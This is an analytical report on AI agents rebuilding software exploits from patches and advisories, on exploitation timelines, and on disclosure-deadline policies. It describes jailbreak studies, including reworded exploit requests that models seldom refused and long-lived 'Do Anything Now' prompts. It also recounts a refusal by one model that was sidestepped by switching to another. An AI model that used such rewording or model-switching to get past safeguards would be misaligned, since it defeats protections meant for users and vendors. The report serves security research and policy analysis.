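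Some of the agents' inputs crashed the fixed versions too. Wang and colleagues traced these crashes to 18 incomplete fixes and nine previously unknown flaws that were still in the latest versions. An attacker trying to rebuild an old flaw can therefore accidentally find a way past its fix, or a new flaw.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, gave agents the code changes that had repaired 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked them to crash the unrepaired version. The better of two GPT-5.1 set-ups succeeded for 56 flaws when it also had the developer's message explaining the change, and for 39 when it had only the code. It succeeded for 23 flaws only with the message and for six only without it. Chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain that difference, because when the team repeated the test with the message, the set-up succeeded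 for 11 flaws only the first time and for seven only the second.

Developers sometimes describe a security fix as routine tidying, and 13 of the 100 messages mentioned no flaw that anyone could trigger. The agent still rebuilt six of those 13, but it started with the information that each change was a security fix. A real attacker would first have to pick that change out of thousands of ordinary ones, so the experiment doesn't measure how much protection a bland message gives.

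Most commercial software reaches users without its source code. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the compiled programs from before and after the fix for each of 100 flaws. An agent running on GPT-5.6 triggered 88 flaws and turned 20 into working attacks. Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and exploited six, and Kimi K3 triggered 64 and exploited none.

The team then took the fixed program away for 20 of the flaws. Without it, the GPT-5.6 agent triggered 11 flaws and exploited two. With it, the agent triggered 18 and exploited five. The difference in exploits could be luck, because the agent's results varied between attempts. In a separate check on 20 flaws, it succeeded in 11.7% of single attempts but exploited 25% of the flaws at least once in three attempts. The difference in flaws triggered is more convincing, as is the team's review of the 26 successful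 attacks by all the agents. In 17 of those attacks, the fix pointed to the flaw that the agent exploited. In another four, the agent decided that the repaired flaw was too weak to use and found a different one in the old program.

Adding a written description to the two programs didn't reliably help. On 50 flaws, the GPT-5.6 agent's exploit rate fell from 24% to 20%, and Kimi K3 produced one more exploit. The agents probably already got most of the description's information from the fix. The developers' messages did help in the Linux test, but those agents used an older model and worked on a different kind of program.

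The table sets the main comparisons side by side.

| Test | Model | Flaws | Clue added | Result counted | Success without and with the clue | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 15 | Description | Exploit | 7% and 87% | 29 |
| *CVE-Bench* | GPT-4o | 40 | Description | Exploit | 13% and 25% | 2.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 1,507 | Description | Crash | 3.5% and 9.4% | 2.8 |
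| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 100 | Message explaining the fix | Crash | 39% and 56% | 1.7 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | 20 | Fixed program | Crash | 55% and 90% | 2.9 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | 20 | Fixed program | Exploit | 10% and 25% | 2.7 |

The last column is a rough conversion that none of the studies reports. It estimates k, the factor by which a hint speeds up attackers in the theory section. If an attacker has the same chance of success in every hour of work, then

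k = ln(1 − p₁) / ln(1 − p₀),

where p₀ is the success rate without the clue and p₁ the rate with it. Real flaws differ in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide. The 29 is especially fragile because it depends on a single success without the description, and a second success would have halved it.

The other estimates fall between 1.7 and 2.9. By the break-even condition for hints, a description that makes attackers 2.8 times as fast lowers the risk only if publishing it cuts a 90-day repair to about 32 days. Publicity might speed up a very slow vendor that much, but probably not most vendors.

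Agents have clearly become better at triggering flaws without a hint. Wijayadi and colleagues drew their flaws from the same pool as Wang and colleagues. In 2025, GPT-4.1 triggered 3.5% of the flaws when given the source code but no description. In 2026, GPT-5.6 triggered 55% of a small sample with no description, source code or fix. Part of the rise comes from spending more, roughly $37 a flaw instead of a few dollars, but an attacker can afford that too. Keeping a flaw secret therefore protects it less than it did a year earlier. The tests can't show that hints have become less valuable since 2024, because the flaws and the definitions of success changed along with the models.

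Wijayadi and colleagues had special access with the model developers' safeguards switched off. Those safeguards may stop some of these attempts, but Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer than 10% of slightly reworded requests for exploits. An attacker can also try another model if one refuses.

### The cohttp episode

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, tried a vaguer hint in August 2026. The hint concerned cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to handle web traffic. Someone had used Claude Fable to find a flaw in it that could let a visitor reach files outside the folder a website was set up to share. Madhavapeddy received the report privately through the trading firm Jane Street.

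Before studying the proposed patch in detail, Madhavapeddy (2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*) pointed an agent at the affected code and asked it to look for problems in how the library handled file paths. Claude Fable refused because of its security restrictions. DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and his agent built an attack that worked on a test server in under a minute.

Madhavapeddy then posted the fix publicly for review, which he would normally allow a few days for before releasing the new version within a week or two. About ten minutes after he posted it, his own website began receiving requests that matched the flaw. He concluded that automated watchers were monitoring public code.

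In a social media post the next day, Madhavapeddy (2026) wrote that "the fix is less important than the knowledge of its existence". His trial doesn't support a claim that strong. He gave the agent the affected code and the type of problem, which is far more than the fact that a flaw exists. He also ran the trial only once, on one library, and didn't run the same agent on cohttp without a hint. File paths are an obvious place to look for flaws in web software, so the agent might have found the problem anyway.

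The ten-minute figure is also hard to interpret because automated scanners constantly test websites for this well-known type of flaw, whether or not anyone has just published a fix. The close match to the cohttp flaw makes a connection plausible, but a count of similar requests from earlier weeks would be better evidence. If watchers did pick out the change that quickly, they had done the step that the Linux experiment skipped.

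Even so, the trial is relevant to CERT/CC's warning that a skilled person who knows which feature has a vulnerability can find it. Madhavapeddy is skilled, but the agent did the searching, and a less skilled person could have typed the same request.

### What one example is worth to a defender

Defenders can also generalise from partial information. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a filter could block a type of jailbreak after the filter's makers had seen only a few examples of it. They tested six types against three models. For each type, they had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on the known examples, and trained the filter to recognise them.

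After one example of each type, the best filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6%. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions that were new to the filter, such as the same trick in a different code. The success rate of these attacks fell by 93.6%, and refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Without the invented variations, the average success rate across both sets of attacks was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of variations. Filters that looked for fixed patterns of text did worse on the altered versions, as one would expect of a fix that blocks a phrase.

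A persistent attacker could still succeed after a 93.6% reduction. Suppose an altered jailbreak worked half the time before the filter and about 3% of the time afterwards. An attacker making 50 independent attempts would still have roughly an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers also chose the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the new filter and design around it. They warn that rapid response isn't enough where a single harmful answer could do great damage. The experiment covered only jailbreaks, so it didn't test whether a filter would generalise equally well to prompt injections hidden in emails or web pages.

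The example had to reach the filter's makers, not the public. Reporting a working jailbreak privately to one vendor gives that vendor nearly all the benefit, and reporting it to every affected vendor would let each train its own filter. This favours sharing the jailbreak quickly among vendors over publishing it.

Some defences for ordinary software work without any information about the flaw. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that the GPT-5.6 agent had exploited, this time with standard protections against memory errors switched on. The agent still triggered 15 of the flaws but exploited only two. The protections explain only part of that drop, because luck and technical failures in the test also contributed.

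Agents also add to defenders' work, as the bounty programmes found. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, says the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He says about three-quarters contained something that needed attention.

### Open code and closed AI services

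These experiments raise more concern about publishing a fix before users have it than about the other two forms of partial disclosure. Agents rebuilt 39% of the Linux flaws from the code change alone, and they could also work from compiled programs. When open-source developers post a fix for review days before releasing it, attackers can study it before users can install it. Private review avoids this, but fewer people then check whether the fix works.

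Naming a flaw's type and the affected feature also looks riskier than it used to, though the best evidence for descriptions that vague is a single trial by Madhavapeddy. None of these tests used a notice as sparse as Project Zero's, so they are not a reason to stop publishing such notices.

The results apply most directly to the parts of AI products that run on users' computers and to the open-source libraries inside them. They may not apply to a closed service such as ChatGPT. The agents in *CyberBinGym* had no source code, but they could take the old program apart, run it as often as they liked and compare it with the fixed one. An attacker on a closed service has no copy of either version. Every attempt goes through the vendor's servers, where staff may notice it and close the account, and a server-side fix replaces the old version, so the attacker can't compare the two.

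Other differences help the attacker. Most of the programs in these tests failed through memory errors, which take precise technical work to exploit. Prompt injections don't require that work, so a short description of one, such as the single fact Varonis started from in its work on Reprompt, could help an attacker more than a description did in any of these experiments.

Vendors could measure how much a disclosure helps someone rebuild an attack. They can keep a private copy of an assistant from before a fix, give different agents either no information, a one-line notice or the full report, and count how many in each group recover the attack. Outsiders can't run this test once the old version is no longer available.

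## Observed exploitation after disclosure

In experiments, AI agents can turn a patch or a description of a flaw into an attack, but real attackers have limited time and many flaws to choose from. Security companies record real attacks, mostly on ordinary software. In these records, attackers use some flaws before a fix exists and others within hours of publication, but they aren't known to have used the great majority.

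### What time-to-exploit figures count

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit was −7 days in 2025. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

Mandiant measures time to exploit from the vendor's release of a patch, so a negative number means that the attack came before the patch. The attackers may have learned of the flaw from someone else. If a finder publishes an unpatched flaw and someone attacks the next day, before a patch is released, the time to exploit is negative.

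A few extreme cases can also move a mean a long way. Suppose attackers first use three flaws 60 days before the patch and seven others ten days after it. The mean is −11 days, even though most of the flaws were first used after the patch. Mandiant's mean for 2023 was five days, but it left out 15 unusually late cases that would have raised it to 47 days, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*.

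In Google's data, attacks on most exploited flaws began before the patch was released. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that this was true of 97 (70%) of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant studied for 2023. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 such flaws, which it calls zero-days, for 2025.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, gets very different results by counting from the day a CVE is published. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) identified 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Attackers had used 29% of them on or before the day the CVE was published. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), the share was 23% of 495 flaws, and the median time from CVE publication to exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80.

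VulnCheck's median is so much longer partly because its list includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to use. Mandiant's 2023 study covered only flaws disclosed that year, so it couldn't include attacks that came years later. The fall from 120 days to 80 may be due to growth in the number of new CVEs, which rose by 45% in six months, rather than to faster attackers. When a larger share of the available flaws is new, a larger share of the flaws that attackers pick will be new too.

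The CVE date is also a poor substitute for the date of disclosure. *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) gives the extreme example of a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983 but has a CVE number from 1999. The article criticises the website of the same name, which shows the time to exploit falling from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days. The site defines this time as the time to confirmed exploitation in one place and as the time until an exploit is available in another. Few people were systematically recording attacks in 2018, which also distorts the trend.

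The site counted 320 zero-days for 2024. VulnDB, the commercial database that Jericho works on, had 89, and Charrier and colleagues at Google had 78. Jericho has an interest in promoting VulnDB, but Google's similar count supports the criticism.

| Source | Counting starts | Flaws counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Patch release | Flaws exploited in 2025 | Mean of −7 days |
| Garrity | CVE publication | First known exploitation in 2025 | Median of 120 days |
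| Garrity | CVE publication | First known exploitation in January to June 2026 | Median of 80 days |
| Zero Day Clock, described by Jericho | CVE publication or public disclosure | 3,515 pairs of CVEs and exploits | 1.6 days |

It is unclear whether attackers sped up in 2026. The most recent broad study, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026) in *Google*. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The researchers attribute the rise to fast attacks on selected high-risk flaws rather than a large number of zero-days. They think it is possible that attackers are using language models to study patches and announcements.

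Garrity found no such rise. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of CVE publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in the 2025 figures and 196 in the 2024 figures. The two studies cover different flaws. Google's also includes July and August, when more than 10,000 new vulnerabilities were disclosed each month, so an increase that began in either month would appear only in Google's figures.

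### How few flaws attackers use

In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws was 1.4% of the number of new CVEs, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). This is compatible with reports that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists, because the figures in those reports cover only the flaws that attackers use.

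The same six months show how both can be true. If 495 exploited flaws were 1.4% of the new CVEs, there were about 35,000 new CVEs. Attackers had used 116 of the 495 (23%) by the day the CVE was published, but those 116 were only about one in 300 of the new CVEs.

Many of the newly exploited flaws counted in the 1.4% were published in earlier years, so the figure is not the share of flaws that attackers will ever use, though it is often mistaken for that. Only 47.7% of the flaws added to VulnCheck's list in 2025 had 2025 CVE identifiers, according to VulnCheck (2026). By the end of that year, attackers had used about 1% of the CVEs from 2025, and that share can only grow.

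The number of exploited flaws can also grow while the percentage stays low. More than 67,000 new CVEs had appeared by late September 2026, and Greig reports that experts projected 96,000 by the end of December. If the ratio stayed at 1.4%, that total would mean about 1,340 newly exploited flaws, compared with 884 in 2025.

The 1.4% figure is a poor estimate of the risk for a particular flaw, because the total includes flaws in obscure products and flaws that give an attacker little. Attackers are known to have used 28% of the 2023 flaws that had public exploit code, according to Help Net Security. That rate is probably higher partly because researchers prefer to write exploit code for flaws that attackers would also want.

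Mandiant found no consistent relationship between the release of exploit code and the timing of attacks. Attackers exploited a flaw in WooCommerce Payments, a plugin for online shops, soon after exploit code came out. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's network software, despite immediate publicity and public exploit code. The WooCommerce flaw was easy to exploit automatically on many sites, while the Fortinet flaw required getting past several protections against memory errors. Many prompt injections are more like the WooCommerce flaw, so attackers may exploit flaws in AI assistants sooner than the average for ordinary software suggests.

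### Attacks on AI software that users install

Of the 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 28 were in AI products. These products included tools for building models and running AI agents, many of them open source. VulnCheck saw attacks using ten of the 28 flaws on its honeypots, or decoy computers. In attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, intruders stole credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, and installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

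Users may have less than a day to respond to an advisory. Sysdig (2026), a cloud security company, recorded the first attempts to exploit another Langflow flaw 20 to 21 hours after the advisory came out. Attempts came from six internet addresses within 48 hours. Four of these addresses sent identical attacks within minutes of each other and probably belonged to one operator, so there may have been only three attackers.

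Attackers were even faster with Marimo, an open-source notebook program for data science. Its developers disclosed a critical flaw on 8 April 2026, and the first attack Sysdig saw came 9 hours and 41 minutes later. *CVE-2026-39987* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attacker finished stealing credentials in under three minutes and that no exploit code was public at the time. SecurityWeek's *Critical Marimo Flaw Exploited Hours After Public Disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacker built the exploit from the advisory.

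These times are upper limits on the delay, because someone may have attacked a real user before reaching a decoy. They are also probably unrepresentative, because a security company has much more reason to write about an attack that came within ten hours than about an advisory that nobody acted on for months. The two cases show that attacks can come within a day, but not how often they do.

The Langflow case also shows how official records can make attackers look slower than they were. Sysdig's decoys caught attempts on 18 March, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March, as SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* (2026) reports. Using CISA's date would give a delay of about eight days between disclosure and exploitation, instead of less than one.

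Withholding exploit code protected Marimo's users for less than half a day. Someone who checked for updates every morning could have lost their credentials before learning of the flaw. Attackers could have studied the repaired code even if the developers had published a shorter advisory. Automatic updates or a way to disable the affected feature remotely would probably have protected more people than a vaguer description.

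### Abuse of hosted assistants

Security companies can put a vulnerable copy of Langflow on a decoy computer and watch for attacks. They can't do this with ChatGPT or Copilot, which run on the vendor's servers. Lists of exploited flaws also rely heavily on CVEs, and vendors don't always issue one for a server-side fix. Jericho's database contains more than 800 exploited flaws without a CVE, but somebody had to notice those attacks. Attackers could therefore be exploiting flaws in hosted assistants without it showing up in the statistics.

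The finders and vendors of the Copilot and ChatGPT leaks generally reported no known attacks. Such reports are more reassuring when the finder or vendor was likely to notice an attack. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 20% chance that attackers used a leak before the fix. A vendor's report of no attacks lowers that chance to about 2% if the vendor would notice 90% of such attacks, but only to about 18% if it would notice 10%. Vendors could make their statements more useful by explaining which logs they searched, how far back the logs went and whether the search could find the researchers' own test attacks.

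Outsiders could run their own limited test by connecting an assistant to a mailbox full of invented documents and fake passwords, then watching for anyone trying to use those passwords. The test would catch attackers who send malicious emails widely, but not those who choose their victims carefully.

Attackers do abuse AI services in other ways. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes QUIETVAULT, malware that looked for AI tools on computers it had infected and gave them ready-made prompts to help find access tokens. It used the tools' ordinary abilities, so there was no flaw in them for a researcher to disclose. The report also mentions attackers who try to copy companies' models through "distillation attacks". A vendor may notice model copying more easily than a stolen inbox, because copying a model usually takes many queries and a leak can take one email.

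Jailbreaks leave a clearer public record because people post them openly. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, first released in 2023) studied jailbreak prompts collected from online communities. Its final version identified five prompts that succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the oldest of which had been online for more than 240 days. These were the most effective of more than a thousand prompts, so the typical one may have stopped working much sooner. A prompt can also stay online after people stop using it. Still, publication alone didn't lead OpenAI to block every prompt quickly. Current models have different safeguards, so the 240-day figure reflects how vendors responded then and doesn't predict how long a jailbreak posted today would work.

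### Which attacks disclosure caused

Disclosure can't have caused an attack that came before it, but the usual statistics don't reliably identify such attacks. Google defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before a patch was public, even if a finder had already published it. VulnCheck's count has a similar problem because it counts attacks that came before CVE publication. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), Garrity said that some flaws appeared in public advisories, then came under attack, and only later received a CVE. Disclosure may have prompted those attacks.

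The statistics also record only the first attack on each flaw. In 2025, at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before a patch existed, and three more began using it after the patches came out in July, according to Help Net Security. The early attacks make the flaw a zero-day, but the three later groups may have learned of it from the patches or from publicity about those attacks. Disclosure can therefore spread attacks that began before it, which the time to first exploitation doesn't measure.

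An AI agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. Greig reports that Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. Six groups are very unlikely to have found the same flaw independently and all started exploiting it that week.

The same reasoning applies to Marimo. Suppose an attacker had a 1% chance of finding the flaw unaided on any given day, which is a high rate for ordinary software. The chance of that happening in the 9 hours and 41 minutes after disclosure would be about 0.4%. The attack almost certainly came when it did because of the advisory. Silence might not have been safer, though, because users wouldn't have known to update and an attacker might have found the flaw later.

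Once a flaw is public, companies can search their old traffic logs for earlier attempts to exploit it. This can help separate attacks prompted by disclosure from those already under way. If a company finds no attempts before disclosure and hundreds afterwards, disclosure is the likely cause. But many companies keep logs for only 90 days, and Mandiant found that intruders using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for 393 days on average, so evidence of the first attack may be gone by the time anyone searches.

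The content of an attack can also suggest whether the attacker learned of the flaw from its disclosure. If attackers copy an unusual variable name or a mistake from an advisory's sample code, they probably read the advisory. If they reach the same flaw by an unpublished route, they may have found it themselves. Vendors of hosted assistants could compare the prompts in their logs with published ones, although attackers can easily reword a prompt they copied.

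Separate dates for the advisory, the patch, the exploit code and the attacks would also let researchers see which release tends to come before attacks. Jericho says the security company Flashpoint, which owns VulnDB, records eight dates for each flaw, including disclosure, the release of exploit code and the first known attack. CISA publishes the date it lists a flaw but not the date of the first attack, though Jericho thinks the agency must know that date in some cases.

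None of these records shows what happens after a bare notice that a flaw exists. Like CERT/CC, Jericho thinks such a notice helps attackers, but offers no measurements. A coordinator that handles many reports could test this by announcing some flaws early and keeping similar ones quiet until the patch, chosen at random, then comparing attacks on the two groups. The trial would need thousands of flaws because so few are attacked, and it would work best for software that security companies can install on decoy systems.

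## Disclosure deadlines and why they are being shortened

A finder who sets a disclosure deadline has to guess how long a flaw will stay secret and how quickly the vendor can fix it. Finders who report hundreds of flaws learn how often these guesses are wrong, so their deadlines are some evidence of how long a deadline should be. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines within three days of each other. Neither published figures on how often someone else finds a flaw during an embargo, so readers can't check whether the beliefs behind the new deadlines are right.

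### From 45 days to 90

Since 2000, CERT/CC has normally published vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, even if the vendor has no patch. Project Zero chose a 90-day deadline when it began work in 2014, and in 2021 it adopted a "90+30" policy to give users time to install the fix. If the vendor released a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details. Otherwise it published on day 90, unless the vendor used the 14-day grace period, in which case it published on day 120. For flaws already under attack, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

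### Project Zero's fixed dates

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced this with a policy it calls "Full X". It now publishes each flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has released a fix. X is currently 90, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich lists exceptions for flaws under attack, flaws whose details are already public, and vendors that ask for publication. Project Zero may still give extra time for hardware flaws, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

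Suppose a vendor releases a fix 47 days after the report. Under the old rule, Project Zero would have published the details on day 77. It now waits until day 90, so for now this vendor's users get 13 more days to update. Users also get extra time, in varying amounts, after any other fix released before day 60. From February, Project Zero will publish the details on day 60, 13 days after this vendor's fix, and from 2028 it will publish them on day 30, 17 days before the fix.

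The new rule also gives vendors a better reason to release fixes quickly. Under the old rule, users had 30 days to update before publication, whether the fix took ten days or 80. Now, for each day sooner that a vendor releases a fix, users get another day to update.

Silvanovich gives three reasons for the change, all related to language models. First, attackers find flaws faster, and several people are more likely to find the same one, so an embargo protects users for less time. Second, attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the 30-day installation period mostly creates a false sense of secrecy. Third, Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't keep negotiating with vendors over each one.

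The experiments described earlier support the first reason, since GPT-5.6 triggered about half the flaws in a small sample without a description or a patch. The second is plausible but probably too strong. In Pu and colleagues' Linux test, the agent reproduced noticeably more flaws when it had the developer's explanation as well as the code change. Project Zero's reports usually explain much more than a developer's message, so publishing them sooner may help attackers who couldn't have understood the patch without them.

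Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, had already gone further. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that embargoes matter much less now because attackers can ask their own models to find the same flaws. He thinks the hard part for both sides is telling real flaws from false alarms. But that difficulty is a reason to keep confirmed reports private, because publishing one shows attackers which of the many possible flaws their models flagged is real.

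The third reason, workload, is relevant to hosted AI products. Silvanovich says it is particularly hard to agree on whether a vendor has fixed a bug when the code never reaches users. Under the old rule, a vendor that had only blocked one wording of a prompt injection could have claimed a fix and asked for the extra 30 days. With a fixed date, nobody has to agree on whether the bug is fixed before publication. Project Zero will still check for fixes and tell vendors when one is missing. It has also dropped its separate policy for variants, so a variant of an old flaw presumably gets a new period of X days.

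Before choosing the schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most. They worried mainly that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their repair processes. They also warned that a strict deadline could lead vendors to fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones from other sources, and that vendors who had no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero accepted that embargoes still have some short-term benefit, and chose to shorten them gradually.

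The gradual schedule protects users only if vendors fix flaws faster. In Project Zero's 2026 table, half of the reports that were at least 90 days old had taken about 70 days or more to fix. At that pace, at least half of such flaws would become public before they were fixed under a 60-day deadline. The schedule also does little to address the concern that deadlines distort vendors' priorities, because a 30-day deadline will distort them more than a 90-day one unless vendors can fix everything quickly by then.

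### Anthropic's two deadlines

Anthropic announced its new policy on 16 November. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it will give vendors 30 days to deal with flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, down from 90 days for both. If the vendor releases a patch, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. The seven-day limit for flaws under active attack remains the same.

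Anthropic argues that the old disclosure norms assumed that bugs were fixed at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. It says rediscovery is now more common, but gives no rate. Some of the increase may come from several security teams running similar models on the same popular projects. Those rediscoveries still matter for disclosure timing, because attackers can run the same models, but they may be weak evidence about rediscovery in software that few people examine.

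The table shows the day on which the details would be published under each policy, depending on when the vendor releases a fix. If there is no patch, Anthropic is assumed to publish in full at its deadline.

| Policy | Fix on day 20 | Fix on day 47 | Fix on day 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 50 | 77 | 113 |
| Project Zero, now | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | 60 | 60 | 60 (before the fix) |
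| Project Zero, from January 2028 | 30 | 30 (before the fix) | 30 (before the fix) |
| Anthropic from 2027, high or critical severity | 50 | 30 (before the fix) | 30 (before the fix) |
| Anthropic from 2027, other flaws | 50 | 45 (before the fix) | 45 (before the fix) |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. The break-even condition for hints in the theory section supports her argument, because a more dangerous flaw makes both early publication and long secrecy worse, and the two effects cancel out. Anthropic's distinction by severity makes more sense as a way to tell a busy maintainer which report to deal with first. Project Zero needs it less because it reports only fairly serious flaws.

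Anthropic and Project Zero also differ on whether to wait after a patch. Anthropic waits 30 days, which gives users time to update but makes the deadline much more important to the vendor. If a vendor patches a serious flaw on day 29, the details stay private until day 59, but if it patches on day 31, they are already public. The vendor therefore has a strong incentive to release even a weak fix by day 29, and Anthropic may have to argue about whether it counts. Project Zero's fixed date avoids both problems, but leaves users less time to install a fix that arrives just before it.

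Anthropic allows more exceptions. It will agree on a separate timeline for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The new deadlines also don't cover AI-generated findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those findings.

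Anthropic acknowledges that shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch or another way to reduce the risk where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

The new deadlines will speed up vendors only if vendors expect Anthropic to enforce them. Anthropic says it still holds unpublished reports of serious flaws that are past its existing 90-day deadline, and it is giving the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz points out that these flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. Maintainers who saw Anthropic leave the 90-day deadline unenforced may doubt that it will enforce the new one.

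### The case for leaving more time

OpenAI also expected AI to find many more bugs, but favored flexible timelines for that reason. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) predicts that models will find increasingly complex bugs, which may take more collaboration and time to fix properly. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the vendor seems unlikely to act.

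Flexible timelines suit a flaw that takes months to repair, but a vendor has less reason to hurry if it doesn't know when OpenAI will disclose the flaw publicly. Both documents are more than a year older than the new deadlines, so OpenAI might decide differently today.

Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system to businesses, has argued that speed should not override coordination. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, writes that the speed of AI can't outweigh the need for a process built on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same argument in Spanish. Specialists still have to confirm each finding, assess its real effect, develop a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software.

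Red Hat gives two examples from Linux. The researchers who found a flaw called Copy Fail told the developers of the Linux kernel but not the companies that supply Linux systems to customers. Somebody leaked details of another flaw, Dirty Frag, and the researcher Hyunwoo Kim then had to disclose it on a public email thread before anyone could develop patches. Copy Fail supports Red Hat's case for bringing in more companies before publication, but Dirty Frag complicates it because every additional company is another possible source of a leak.

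A longer embargo can lead to a better fix but still fail to keep the flaws secret, as happened in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language that many websites use. According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), the security firm Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August, and another firm, Wiz, sent its own report on 24 August. On 18 September, OpenAI independently reported the same root cause and more ways to attack it. PHP released the fixes on 21 October, 71 days after the first report.

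A 30-day deadline would have made the first flaw public on 10 September, eight days before OpenAI sent the extra attack routes. If PHP's developers had rushed out a fix by then, it might not have covered those routes.

But the flaws didn't stay secret for the full 71 days. Their identifying numbers leaked on 20 October, and PHP brought the release forward by a day. Calif then mistakenly posted a demonstration video. The software company Chainguard, which had received the patch under embargo, shipped it more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said attacks had begun. The PHP Foundation objected that its team had found no working public exploit.

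Lorenc also said that one of the researchers had mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, and that his team found the same bugs that night with a leading AI model. Moussouris concludes that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands". If the hint named nothing more than PHP, this is the best evidence so far against notices like those in Project Zero's Reporting Transparency trial, which also name a product. But Lorenc doesn't say exactly what his team knew, and there was no comparison with a search done without the hint.

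### Flaws in the labs' own products

All these deadlines apply to flaws that the labs report to others. The labs give outsiders who report flaws in AI products much less control over publication.

Anthropic's bounty terms set no limit on how long a finder must keep a bug secret. But Anthropic gives other companies a shorter deadline because someone else may soon find the same bug, and this is just as true of bugs in Claude.

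OpenAI's two policies are more alike, because it normally asks for consent before publishing and expects finders to do the same. But OpenAI reserves the right to publish if a vendor hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence", and the bounty rules described earlier don't give finders an equivalent right. OpenAI also says it generally won't take part in other companies' bug bounties, which keeps it free of the confidentiality terms these programmes often impose.

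Google is more consistent in one respect, because Project Zero applies its deadlines to Google's own products. This policy covers only flaws that Project Zero finds, so it doesn't give an outsider who reports a Gemini leak the same right to publish.

The labs could argue that prompt injections take longer to fix than ordinary bugs. Anthropic's policy allows extra time for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, which would include many prompt injections. But under that policy Anthropic works out a timeline with the vendor, while its bounty terms let Anthropic decide alone. The vendor of a hosted product can also make a server-side fix, which most open-source projects can't.

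Even so, the vendors in the case histories were slow by Anthropic's new standard. For the ChatGPT and Copilot leaks with known report dates, vendors released only one fix within 30 days, OpenAI's first attempt at the link prompt, and it failed. With a 30-day deadline, the finders would have published all the other leaks before a fix, unless the deadline had made the vendors work faster.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

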